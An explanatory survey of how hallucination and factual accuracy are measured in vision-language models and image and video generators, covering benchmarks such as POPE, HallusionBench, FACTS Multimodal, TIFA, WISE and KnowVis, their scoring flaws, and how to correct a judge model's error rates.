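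CHAIR scores also depend on the wording of the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five models first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The second request made MiniGPT-4's captions nearly five times as long. The share of its captions containing an invented object rose from 9.5% to 31.5%, but the share of named objects that were invented rose only from 6.7% to 9.2%, so most of the increase probably came from naming more objects. The change in wording also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on the per-object rate.

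CHAIR is still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks models to describe each image in detail in up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and counts the whole description as one caption. The 2018 captions were single sentences, so CHAIRs figures from the two periods are not comparable.

### Yes-or-no questions about objects

Li, Du and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to remove the effect of caption length. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They used 500 images with six questions each, half of them about objects that are there. They chose the absent objects in three ways. For a photo of a desk with a laptop and a keyboard but no mouse, these could work as follows:

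- **Random sampling** picks any absent type of object, such as a giraffe.
- **Popular sampling** picks an absent type that is common in the whole collection, such as a car.
- **Adversarial sampling** picks an absent type that often appears together with the objects in the photo, such as a mouse.

The last two are based on what models invented in their captions. On average, about half of the invented objects in an image were among the ten most common types in the collection.

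The sampling method strongly affects the results. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, recognised about 94% of the objects present in the images, whichever method was used. Its published accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly said yes to 16% of absent objects with random sampling, 31% with popular sampling and 45% with adversarial sampling. A POPE score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states the method.

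POPE's main score is F1, which rewards a habit of saying yes. A model that says yes to everything has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 is

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

Tossing a coin would give an F1 of 0.5, which is lower than the F1 from answering yes to every question, although both methods answer half the questions correctly. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in two of the three tests.

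F1 can rank a model that almost always says yes above a more accurate one. In a version of the adversarial test where software labelled the objects, LLaVA said yes 99.4% of the time and MiniGPT-4 about half the time. MiniGPT-4 answered 61.9% of the questions correctly and LLaVA 49.8%, but LLaVA had the higher F1, 66.4 against 62.7. Li, Du and colleagues also published accuracy and the share of yes answers, and either figure shows the problem.

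LLaVA's habit of answering yes also weakens one of their arguments for POPE. Across four wordings of the questions, LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 points for CHAIRi across four wordings of the caption request. But LLaVA was saying yes almost regardless of the question, which would keep its score stable on nearly any test. All four F1 scores were within two points of the 66.7 that a constant yes would earn.

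The comparison with captions is better evidence for POPE, because MiniGPT-4's short answers mostly agreed with its free-form captions. When asked whether objects were present, the model answered no for 1,445 of them, and only five of those appeared in its captions. Its captions mentioned 1,034 objects, and it answered yes for 961 of these when asked.

POPE's questions cover only whether an object is in the image. *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about the attributes of objects that are present. In the hardest of these, the false attribute belongs to something else in the same image. If a red car is parked beside a blue bus, the question might be whether the car is blue. A model that detects blue but doesn't connect it to the right object will fail.

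### Altering the picture and asking again

A model can correctly say that a dining room contains chairs without using the picture, because most dining rooms do. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by changing pictures so that the usual answer became wrong. Without a picture, OpenAI's GPT-4V correctly answered a question about which US state lies farthest north. It gave the same answer when shown a map with Delaware and Arizona swapped.

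The benchmark has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images. People edited 181 of the images by hand, flipping them, covering parts of them, or changing colours, objects or lettering. Some questions can only be answered by looking at the picture, such as whether two circles are the same size. A model may already know the answers to others, and the testers ask these both with and without an image.

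The most demanding score is question-pair accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V answered 67.6% of individual questions correctly but scored only 31.4% on question-pair accuracy. Random answers scored 15.6%, and 13 of the 15 models scored lower than that. A model can score below chance because giving the same answer for every version fails whenever the edit changes the right answer.

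Guan and colleagues also directly measured each model's tendency to answer yes, by taking the share of questions it answered yes and subtracting the share whose correct answer is yes. The difference was 27 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7 for GPT-4V.

They then sorted the failures by cause. If a model answered correctly for the original picture and repeated that answer for the edited one, they attributed the error to memory and called it "language hallucination". They called a misreading of the picture a "visual illusion". Although they stress that models rely too much on language, they classed only 22% of GPT-4V's failures as language hallucination and 46% as visual illusion; the rest were mixed or uncertain. Even the 22% may be too high, because a model that failed to notice a small edit would also repeat its answer.

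Some questions use a series of video frames in the original or reversed order, so a car that is parking in one appears to be leaving in the other. GPT-4V could not tell the two orders apart in the examples Guan and colleagues examined. CHAIR and POPE would not detect this error because the same objects appear in both orders.

### FACTS Multimodal: complete and free of contradictions

Yes-or-no tests don't show whether a model can write a useful answer. Someone who asks about a photo usually wants several facts, and an answer can fail by leaving out an important one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Multimodal, a test that scores omissions as well as errors. It is one of four tests that Google released as a set in December 2025. The other three cover answers given from memory, found with a search tool, or based on a supplied document.

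The test has 711 public questions and 811 private ones. They require a model to describe pictures in detail, read charts, identify objects, and reason about scenes. Many also require knowledge from outside the picture, such as the genus of a butterfly, so the score combines faithfulness and factuality.

For each question, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked some as essential. A judge model then makes two decisions about each answer:

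1. **Coverage:** does the answer include the essential facts?
2. **No contradiction:** is the answer free of claims that conflict with the listed facts, common knowledge or the image?

An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both. One question includes an image of a mural of the letters A to I, with H and I in yellow to spell "hi". The model's answer included all four essential facts but said the artist's signature was white and inside the mural, when it is black and below the mural. The judge failed the answer, even though the signature was on the list of non-essential facts.

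Like the per-response rate, this rule penalizes long answers, so a low score doesn't mean that most of what a model writes is false.

#### How well the judge agrees with people

Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators. For coverage, annotators marked whether the answer supported each essential fact. The share of facts marked as supported by the judge had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the share marked by annotators. With the cut-off for a complete answer set at half of the essential facts, the judge's average F1 across complete and incomplete answers was 72.3. For contradictions, annotators checked each answer sentence by sentence, and the judge's average F1 was 78.2.

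The judge was stricter than the human graders. People agreed with it 63% of the time when it reported a contradiction and 65% of the time when it called an answer incomplete. Its precision and recall imply that it reported contradictions in about 35% of the answers in the comparison, while people found them in about 28%. It called about 56% of answers incomplete, compared with 44% for people. Human graders would probably have given most models higher scores.

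#### The scores

| Model at launch | Covers essential facts | No contradiction | Accurate (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.3% | 65.0% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.8% | 65.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 53.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | 62.2% | 40.1% |
| o3 | 62.2% | 55.7% | 39.9% |
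| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 51.1% | 39.2% |
| o4 mini | 59.1% | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.6% | 49.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 56.0% | 42.6% | 31.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.2% | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 50.9% | 22.0% | 17.7% |

The leading models' accuracy scores have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

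Models with similar accuracy failed for different reasons. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, 21% were complete but contained a contradiction, compared with 16% of GPT-5's (coverage minus accuracy). Another 12% of Gemini's answers were free of contradictions but incomplete, compared with 21% of GPT-5's (no-contradiction score minus accuracy). GPT-5 would suit a user who worries most about false statements, and Gemini would suit one who needs every important fact and can check the answer.

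Grok 4 covered the essential facts about as often as GPT-5, but two-thirds of Grok 4's answers contained a contradiction. A test that checked only for essential facts would have rated the two models nearly equal.

Google DeepMind (2025) noted in its announcement of the results that models generally scored lowest on this part of the FACTS set. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35% fewer on the memory test, but it did no better on images. The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported in March 2026 that Gemini 2.5 Pro still led the public leaderboard with 46.86%, its score at launch. That is weak evidence that progress had stopped, because a leaderboard changes only when someone tests newer models.

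Google built the test and makes the top two models. More than half of the questions are kept private, which makes it harder for any developer to train on them, but Kaggle, which runs the evaluations, is also part of Google. Errors in the judge's verdicts probably add more uncertainty than any favouritism.

### Accepting the truth and a false alternative

A model can also answer correctly with a poor understanding of the picture. The February 2026 study by Mousi and colleagues, whose Arabic dialect results appeared above, was designed to detect this. For a photo of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, the true statement calls it a khanjar, and the two false ones call it a ceremonial dance sword and a hunting knife. A model that accepts all three has recognised that the object is a blade but not what kind.

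The hallucination rate excludes images for which the model rejected the true statement, because the model may have lacked the necessary knowledge. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, accepted 93% of the true statements in Modern Standard Arabic, but for 30% of those images it also accepted a false one. It therefore judged all three statements correctly for about 65% of the images, which would be hard to tell from its F1 score of 0.86.

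A model that recognised every true statement but guessed at random on each false one would have a rate of 75%. AIN, a model built for Arabic, had a rate of 79%, which is no better, so it rejected false statements no more reliably than by guessing.

To exclude questions that a model could answer from the text alone, Mousi and colleagues gave the original multiple-choice questions to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the images and discarded those that both models got right. The remaining statements were hard to check, even for people. In a sample of the data, two annotators agreed only 78% of the time on whether the picture supported a statement. People would presumably also disagree about some of the measured hallucinations.

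The rate was higher in Modern Standard Arabic than in English, and higher still in the Egyptian and Levantine dialects, even where models still accepted most true statements. A company that tests its model only in English could therefore miss much of the problem. Larger models generally did better, but Gemma improved less with size than Qwen did.

Asking for a verdict first and a reason afterwards generally lowered the rate, while asking the model to reason first often raised it, especially in Arabic, possibly because a model reasoning from general knowledge about a region can produce arguments for the false statement before it gives a verdict. The models in this study were all open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger systems trained specifically to reason.

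### Common knowledge or misleading text

When a model gives a false answer about a picture, the developer needs to know where that answer came from. In VTK-Bench, from November 2026, a question about how many propellers a drone has offers three possible answers: 8 matches the picture, 6 matches the misleading text, and 4 matches ordinary drones. The model's choice suggests which source it followed.

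Lu and colleagues first check that each model gives the right answer when the picture, text and common knowledge all support it, and that it gives the common-knowledge answer when it has no picture. Only items that pass both checks count, which was 94% to 98% of them, depending on the model. The main test asks two questions for each item, with different combinations of picture and text.

| Model | Followed the picture | Followed the text | Followed common knowledge |
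|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 69.7% | 1.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51.2% | 8.9% | 39.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 47.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 42.5% | 9.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2% | 13.7% | 52.1% |
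| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

All 11 models chose the common-knowledge answer more often than the one in the misleading text. In the Qwen3-VL family, going from 2 to 32 billion parameters reduced reliance on the misleading text by about five-sixths but reliance on common knowledge by less than a third. The distinction matters because users can't remove what a model learned in training the way they can remove a misleading sentence from a request.

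A model's final choice doesn't show how close the decision was, so Lu and colleagues also used the probabilities each model gave the three answers, dividing each by their sum. If the picture's answer had a probability of 0.60, common knowledge 0.25 and the text 0.05, the shares would be 67%, 28% and 6%. This method ranked the models in nearly the same order as their final choices did. Qwen3.8-27B chose the text's answer only 1.8% of the time but gave it 5.9% of the probability, so the text influenced the model somewhat more than its choices showed.

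A flaw in the design could exaggerate the role of common knowledge. The common-knowledge answer is always option A, while the answers from the picture and the text alternate between B and C. Option A is also the right answer in both preliminary checks. A model that always chose A would therefore pass the checks and then appear to follow common knowledge every time. None of the 11 models always chose A, but even a mild preference for the first option would raise the last column of the table. Rotating all three answers through all three positions would fix this.

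The preliminary checks also don't show that a model can count eight propellers. In the first check, the text and common knowledge both supply the right answer, so the model can pass without counting. If it then can't make out the number in the unusual picture, it may answer four because that is the best guess available. The test would record this as reliance on common knowledge, although the underlying problem was poor vision. HallusionBench has a similar problem. Adding a question that shows the unusual picture without misleading text, and offers only unusual numbers as options, would help separate the two causes.

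### Sounds that a model infers from the picture

When a video has sound, a model may wrongly infer sounds from the images, or objects from the audio. If a clip shows a dog with its mouth open, the model may report barking when the soundtrack contains only traffic. If a dog barks off screen, the model may describe it as visible. AVHBench is a benchmark for errors of this kind.

An ordinary clip is a poor test of whether a model uses the audio, because a dog on screen usually does bark and a guess from the picture is usually right. The tester has to change the sound but keep the picture, for example by making three versions of a clip of a barking dog: one with its own sound, one silent, and one with traffic noise from another recording. The tester then asks whether barking can be heard in each version. The right answers are yes, no and no. A model that guesses from the picture answers yes every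 time and gets one of the three right. Under a rule like HallusionBench's, which requires a right answer for every version, it gets no credit.

POPE's sampling methods also work for sounds. A random question might be about a violin in the dog clip, and an adversarial one about a sound that usually accompanies something visible. "Can you hear barking?" is better wording than "Is the dog barking?" because it is about the sound alone. A model can answer the second question from the picture or the sound, so a correct reply doesn't show which one it used.

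Annotators can make the same mistake as the model. Someone who sees a dog's jaw move may believe there was a faint bark under the traffic. Labels are more reliable if annotators label sounds from the audio alone and objects from the video alone.

Some systems that answer questions about video receive only sampled frames and a transcript of the speech. If such a system reports any other sound, such as a dog barking, it has inferred the sound from the frames or the transcript, even if the report is correct. Removing the soundtrack would quickly reveal this, because the system's answers about barking would not change.

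## Measuring whether generated images and video get facts right

A tester can check a description of a photo against the photo, but a generated picture usually has no original, so the tester has to decide beforehand what it should show. The earliest automatic tests based this decision entirely on the user's prompt, and later ones add facts that the prompt leaves out.

### Turning a prompt into questions

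Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, score a picture by having a vision-language model answer questions about it:

1. A language model splits the prompt into elements, such as objects, colours and positions. It writes two questions about each, for example "Is this a dog?" and "What animal is in the picture?"
2. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone. The software discards any question on which the two models disagree.
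3. A vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the picture. The score is the share it gets right.

These scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for the older CLIPScore, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt.

TIFA can give an image credit for the properties of an object that isn't in it. Suppose the prompt is "a brown dog beside a red ball" and the generator draws a brown cat instead of the dog. The vision-language model may correctly answer no when asked whether there is a dog, but yes when asked whether the dog is brown, because the only animal in the picture is brown.

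*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) records which questions about an image depend on others. If there is no dog, the model skips the questions about the dog's colour and position. The method also uses only one question for each fact.

| Element | TIFA: right answers | Davidsonian Scene Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 of 2 | No |
| Ball | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Brown (the dog) | 2 of 2 | Skipped |
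| Red (the ball) | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Beside | 2 of 2 | Skipped |
| Score | 8/10 = 80% | 2/5 = 40%, or 2/3 = 67% without the skipped questions |

Counting skipped questions as failures is better than leaving them out. A picture of a white dog sitting on the red ball would get three of five facts right, or 60%, but leaving out skipped questions would rank it below the picture with no dog.

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) presents VQAScore, which puts the whole prompt into a single question, "Does this figure show …?", instead of using a list of questions. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes", so a probability of 0.15 for the brown cat gives a score of 0.15.

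Keeping the prompt whole helps when its meaning depends on how the words fit together. In the Winoground test, a method must match two pictures with two captions, such as "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily" and the same sentence with "happily" and "angrily" swapped. Using the same vision-language model, VQAScore got every match right in 29.8% of cases and the Davidsonian Scene Graph in 15.5%, slightly below chance. The Davidsonian Scene Graph splits such a caption into questions like whether someone is talking on the phone, which is true of both pictures. Lin and colleagues raised VQAScore's result to 46.0% with a model they trained for the purpose, while people reached 85.5%. However, a low VQAScore doesn't show which part of the picture is wrong.

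### Facts the prompt leaves out

All three methods measure whether an image matches its prompt, so they can miss factual errors about details the prompt leaves out. *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024) illustrates this limitation with the prompt "A molecule of water". A water molecule has two hydrogen atoms, but the prompt doesn't mention hydrogen, so questions based only on the prompt may not check the number of atoms. An image showing three hydrogen atoms could therefore get full marks.

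In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether generated pictures satisfied a list of facts, then compared those verdicts with automatic scores. VQAScore's rank correlation with the human verdicts was 0.25 in natural science, 0.19 in human civilisation and 0.04 in formal science, which includes mathematics. Their automatic judge reached between 0.88 and 0.95. The comparison favours their judge because it used the same list of facts as the people, while VQAScore had only the prompt. The results still show that a good score for prompt fidelity is almost no evidence that a picture is factually correct.

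### Three ways to supply the facts

A test of world knowledge therefore needs a different source of reference facts. Three earlier benchmarks use written explanations, reference photographs and textbook figures.

#### WISE: written explanations

*WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 prompts, most of which describe the thing to be drawn without naming it, as in "Einstein's favorite musical instrument". The researchers took facts from teaching materials, encyclopedias, sets of common-sense problems and language models. Annotators then revised the prompts and added an explanation of the knowledge each one requires.

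GPT-4o receives the prompt, the explanation and the picture, and gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for consistency with the prompt (C), realism (R) and aesthetic quality (A). The final score is

WiScore = (0.7 × C + 0.2 × R + 0.1 × A) / 2

If a prompt asks for Einstein's instrument, which was the violin, a beautiful, photorealistic picture of a guitar would still score 0.3. A picture that is only partly right can score 0.65 if it is realistic and attractive enough. A set of pictures could therefore in principle average 0.65 without any of them being fully correct, so the average is not the percentage of correct pictures.

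Qwen-Image scored 0.62, the highest in the original comparison among generators that did not reason first. Chemistry was the hardest subject for nearly every model, because the prompts require details such as the colour of a particular solution or flame.

#### T2I-FactualBench: reference photographs

*T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) takes 1,600 specific things, such as dog breeds, dishes and landmarks, and a reference image for each from BabelNet, a large multilingual dictionary and encyclopedia. GPT-4o compares the generated picture with the reference and gives one point each for shape, colour, texture and details.

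A reference image is useful for checking facts that are hard to describe, such as what distinguishes one dog breed from another. Without reference images, the judge's rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.44.

The generators in this study date from 2022 to 2024. The best of them, DALL·E 3, earned 55.5% of the points when the prompt asked only for a picture of a given thing. To test whether missing knowledge was the problem, Huang and colleagues took 100 of the hardest prompts and replaced the specific things with general ones, such as "basset hound dog" with "dog". Flux.1's score rose from 55.3% to 84.3%, so it could draw a general kind of thing convincingly but often got the specific kind wrong.

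Scores on this benchmark can be misleading when the prompts differ. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 46.2% on prompts for a single thing but 68.9% on prompts that combined several, which should be harder. This is probably because a language model wrote the combined prompts and tended to choose familiar subjects.

#### I-HallA: textbook figures

Lim and colleagues built the I-HallA test from 200 prompts and factual images, nearly all of them from five science and history textbooks. GPT-4o explained what made each factual image correct and what was wrong with the image DALL·E 3 made. It then wrote five multiple-choice questions per prompt, which ten graduate students reviewed. To score a new image, GPT-4o looks at it and answers the questions.

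| Pictures | Science | History | All five right, science | All five right, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 66% | 67% | 23% | 13% |
| Factual images | 86% | 87% | 52% | 53% |

The factual images' scores, in the bottom row, set a practical ceiling. Even these images fail the strict version about half the time, so a failure there is weak evidence that a picture is wrong. DALL·E 3's scores may also be unfairly low, because the dataset contains the most plainly wrong of ten pictures per prompt, and the scores seem to be based on those pictures.

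### Current generators on newer tests

Google's Nano Banana image generators have scores on both older and newer tests. The WISE scores below come from *ToolArtist* (2026), a paper on image generators that use tools. The others come from *GenOlympiad* (2026), which also covers physics, quantities, symbols and spatial reasoning.

| Test | Nano Banana | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
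| WISE | 0.89 | – | 0.87 |
| GenOlympiad, relaxed score | 15.3 | 25.4 | 40.0 |
| GenOlympiad, strict score | 5.5 | 12.4 | 23.9 |

WISE scores no longer separate these generators. The original Nano Banana scores slightly higher than Nano Banana Pro on WISE, although Pro scores more than twice as high on GenOlympiad. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana 2 score about the same on GenOlympiad, both well behind Nano Banana Pro.

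Generators can also score high on WISE without having mastered world knowledge. *ToolArtist* gives results for the humanities part of WorldGenBench, where a judge compares each picture with a checklist of details such as local clothing, buildings and plants. Both Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro scored below 32 in every category. A street scene from a particular region has dozens of things to get right, rather than a single object such as an instrument.

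KnowVis (November 2026) has the most carefully documented method of the newer tests. Its main part has 1,622 prompts covering 240 narrow points of knowledge, such as the fact that a convex lens makes parallel rays of light converge. Each prompt has required checks and notes on how to judge them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marks each check passed or failed, and the picture counts as correct only if it passes them all.

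As with the per-response hallucination rate, a picture with even one mistake fails. A sample of 50 prompts averaged nearly six checks per prompt. If a generator had a 90% chance of passing each of six independent checks, only 53% of its pictures would count as correct.

Nano Banana 2 did best of the ten generators. Midjourney V7 was among the weakest on facts despite its attractive pictures, so users can't judge accuracy by how professional an image looks. Kling's Image 3.0 Omni was also near the bottom, which is some reassurance that Yu and colleagues, who work for Kling, didn't design the test to flatter their employer. Their judge missed about a fifth of the errors that people found, so the true share of correct pictures is probably lower than reported.

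### Labels, quantities and positions

In KnowVis, generators passed checks for the right objects more often than checks for relations and annotations. In a lens diagram, for example, a generator may draw the lens and the rays but make the rays meet in the wrong place, or put the label "focal point" on something else.

Common tests of lettering don't detect this kind of mistake. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports results on CVTG-2K, which asks for posters, advertisements and street scenes with two to five pieces of text. The model's word accuracy fell only from 89% with two pieces to 86% with five. But the test only checks that the requested words appear and are spelled correctly, so the heart diagram with swapped labels would get full marks.

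Charts can also contain errors in the drawing itself, because it represents numbers. If a user asks for a bar chart of 20, 40 and 60, the generator might draw bars 2, 4 and 5 centimetres tall with the correct number above each. At the scale of the first two bars, the third represents 50, so the chart understates the largest value by a sixth. A test that checks only the lettering would miss this error. A tester can detect it by measuring the bars, which is more reliable than asking a vision-language model whether the chart looks right.

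*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tests illustrations for the natural sciences. It scores them separately on how well they follow the instructions, how well reasoning enriches the picture, and how precise the content is.

| Generator | Instruction faithfulness | Reasoning enrichment | Semantic precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
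| Seedream 5.0 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Every generator's lowest score was for enrichment, which fits the other tests, where unstated knowledge was also the hardest part. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro had the best precision of the five but the worst faithfulness, so precision alone would be a poor guide to which generator makes the most useful illustration.

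OpenAI states in its card for Images 2.5 that the model improves infographic accuracy, but gives no figure. Public benchmarks don't fill the gap because their developers chose prompts to cover many subjects or to be difficult, not to resemble ordinary requests. There is therefore no good estimate of how often an everyday infographic contains a wrong label or number. Getting one would require a random sample of real requests and experts to check the results.

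### Searching the web and planning first

A generator can get a fact wrong because it lacks the information, because it doesn't infer that the prompt requires it, or because it can't render the fact correctly. Searching the web should help with missing information, and planning should help a generator use the information it has. Neither helps much when the generator can't render the result.

A tester can look for missing knowledge by asking the generator directly. In their study of false claims, Ye and colleagues prompted three generators, including GPT-Image-2, to judge a claim true, false or uncertain and show the verdict in a picture. Software extracted the text from the picture, and GPT-5.4 classified the verdict using both the text and the picture. Testers could do the same for each fact in a benchmark to separate the facts a generator doesn't know from those it knows but fails to draw.

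The clearest evidence on planning comes from BAGEL, an open model that can write out its reasoning before it generates an image. Niu and colleagues compared this with having GPT-4o rewrite the prompt to name the answer, for example by replacing "the plant often gifted on Mother's Day" with "carnation".

| BAGEL's WiScore | Original prompt | With its own reasoning | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
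| Culture | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Physics | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Chemistry | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Overall | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Overall, BAGEL's own reasoning gave most of the improvement that came from telling it the answer. In chemistry it gave less than half, perhaps because BAGEL didn't know the relevant facts. A web search would be most likely to help there.

Image generators often get a picture wrong even when the prompt gives them the right facts. When Yu and colleagues rewrote 240 KnowVis prompts as direct visual instructions, the share of correct pictures rose from 27% to 41%, so most were still wrong. The largest reported gain, from 33% to 67%, was for facts the prompt only implied, but it means very little because it was probably a rise from one correct picture to two. The published percentages fit a split of 199, 38 and 3 prompts among the three types of task, with only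 3 for implied facts.

Extra information can also make generated images less accurate. Huang and colleagues added written descriptions of the specific things to be shown to the prompts. Flux.1 improved on nearly every measure, but Stable Diffusion 3.5's score for combining several things in an image fell from 75.5% to 64.7%, possibly because the long prompts interfered with generation. Giving reference images to a generator built on Stable Diffusion XL raised its accuracy on single things from 45.8% to 84.8%, but its success at showing them in a requested action, state or setting fell from 65.8% to 50.8%. A generator that largely copies its reference images would produce this pattern.

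*Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) found that retrieving material from the web improved the I-HallA scores of generators from OpenAI, Google and Qwen. The gains were smaller than on the paper's own benchmark because strong generators already get most textbook facts right without it. Search should help more with recent events and obscure subjects, but it can also introduce errors, since a generator may retrieve a wrong number and reproduce it exactly.

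OpenAI's Images 2.0 combines planning and search in thinking mode. OpenAI compared the safety of thinking mode and instant mode but published no comparison of their factual accuracy. Based on research on other generators, thinking mode is probably more accurate, but that research can't show by how much. A useful test would run the same prompts in instant mode, with planning alone, and with planning and search, and would include some facts too recent to be in the model's training data.

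### Video: physics and the order of events

Many of these methods also work on video if they are applied to individual frames. Lin and colleagues average VQAScore over evenly spaced frames from a clip. On a set of human-rated videos, this average matched the ratings better than earlier measures did, and four frames worked almost as well as the full 36. This suggests that the ratings depended little on movement, and the researchers say that the score doesn't assess motion.

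An average has the same value whatever order the frames come in. Suppose the prompt is "a woman cracks an egg, whisks it and pours it into a pan", and the video shows her whisking, then cracking the egg, then pouring. Each action is there, so the frame scores may all be high. To test the order, a tester can note when each event begins and compare every pair:

order score = pairs of events in the right order / all pairs

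Here cracking and whisking are in the wrong order and the other two pairs are right, so the score is 2/3. Playing the clip backwards is a simple way to check any automatic judge of event order, because a judge that gives the same score both ways isn't measuring order. GPT-4V, an older model, failed a similar check in HallusionBench.

Physical plausibility also depends on change over time. A ball dropped from rest falls a distance of ½gt² in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the distances it covers in the first three equal intervals are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5. A tester can track the ball and check this ratio without knowing the size of the scene, provided that the camera is still and air resistance is small. If a generated ball covers the same distance in every interval, its motion is wrong, even though each frame may look perfect.

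Few scenes follow a simple formula, so Physics-IQ, a benchmark for video generators, uses films of real experiments. The generator receives the beginning of a film and continues it, and software compares the continuation with what actually happened. This works well for events with a predictable outcome, such as one ball striking another. It is less fair for a breaking glass, which could shatter in many equally realistic ways. For events like that, testers have to ask people whether the clip looks plausible, and people can overlook small violations of physics.

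A video can also pass every physics test and be factually wrong. For example, a realistic video of a historic ship sinking may show the wrong end going under first. Detecting such an error requires reference facts about the event and a judge that can follow the order of events. WISE, T2I-FactualBench, I-HallA and KnowVis supply facts, but all four score still images.

### Answers that mix text and pictures

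A generated recipe might have four written steps with a picture for each. If the pictures for steps two and three are swapped, each sentence and picture is still correct on its own, but the reader sees the dough in the oven while reading about kneading it. A test that scores the text and the pictures separately would miss the swap.

A tester can detect the swap by computing VQAScore for all 16 combinations of step and picture and checking whether each picture scores highest with its own step. This only tests whether the pictures are in the right places. To find a contradiction within a step, such as three eggs in the text and two in the picture, a tester can generate questions from the written step, as TIFA does from a prompt.

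The judge needs a third option besides pass and fail, because many sentences in an ordinary answer state facts that can't be seen, such as when a lighthouse was built. KnowVis uses "not applicable" for optional details. As with refusals, the tester should report how often the judge chooses this option.

The benchmark Interleaved Scene Graph applies a similar idea to whole answers. It records how blocks of text and images should relate, then uses questions to test those relations. Text and images can agree and both be false, so a test of factuality would also have to check them against an outside source.

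## Why the benchmarks themselves are hard to trust

Almost every rate quoted so far depends on a judge model, human labels, or both. In both safety and factuality tests, errors in the judge or the labels can be larger than the difference between the systems being tested.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Two figures describe how well a judge model works. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge flags, which is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, or 1 minus the false positive rate. The rate that a test reports mixes correct flags with false ones:

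observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

OpenAI's grader flagged an unsafe picture for 1.09% of adversarial prompts to the Sunburst version of Images 2.5. OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors but doesn't report the grader's sensitivity or specificity. The table assumes a sensitivity of 90% and counts blocked requests as showing no unsafe picture.

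| Specificity | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0109 / 0.900 | 1.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.0059 / 0.895 | 0.66% |
| 99% | 0.0009 / 0.890 | 0.10% |
| 98.9% | −0.0001 / 0.889 | Below zero |

Changing specificity by half a percentage point changes the corrected rate more than sixfold. In the last row, false alarms alone would account for every picture the grader reported as unsafe. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 99.5%, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 70% raises the corrected rate only from 0.66% to 0.85%.

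The same judge can overstate the rate of a rare failure and understate the rate of a common one. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it switches from overstating to understating at a true rate of about 9%. If OpenAI's grader had that accuracy, the 22.0% of Images 2.0 pictures it called violative would be corrected to 23.6%.

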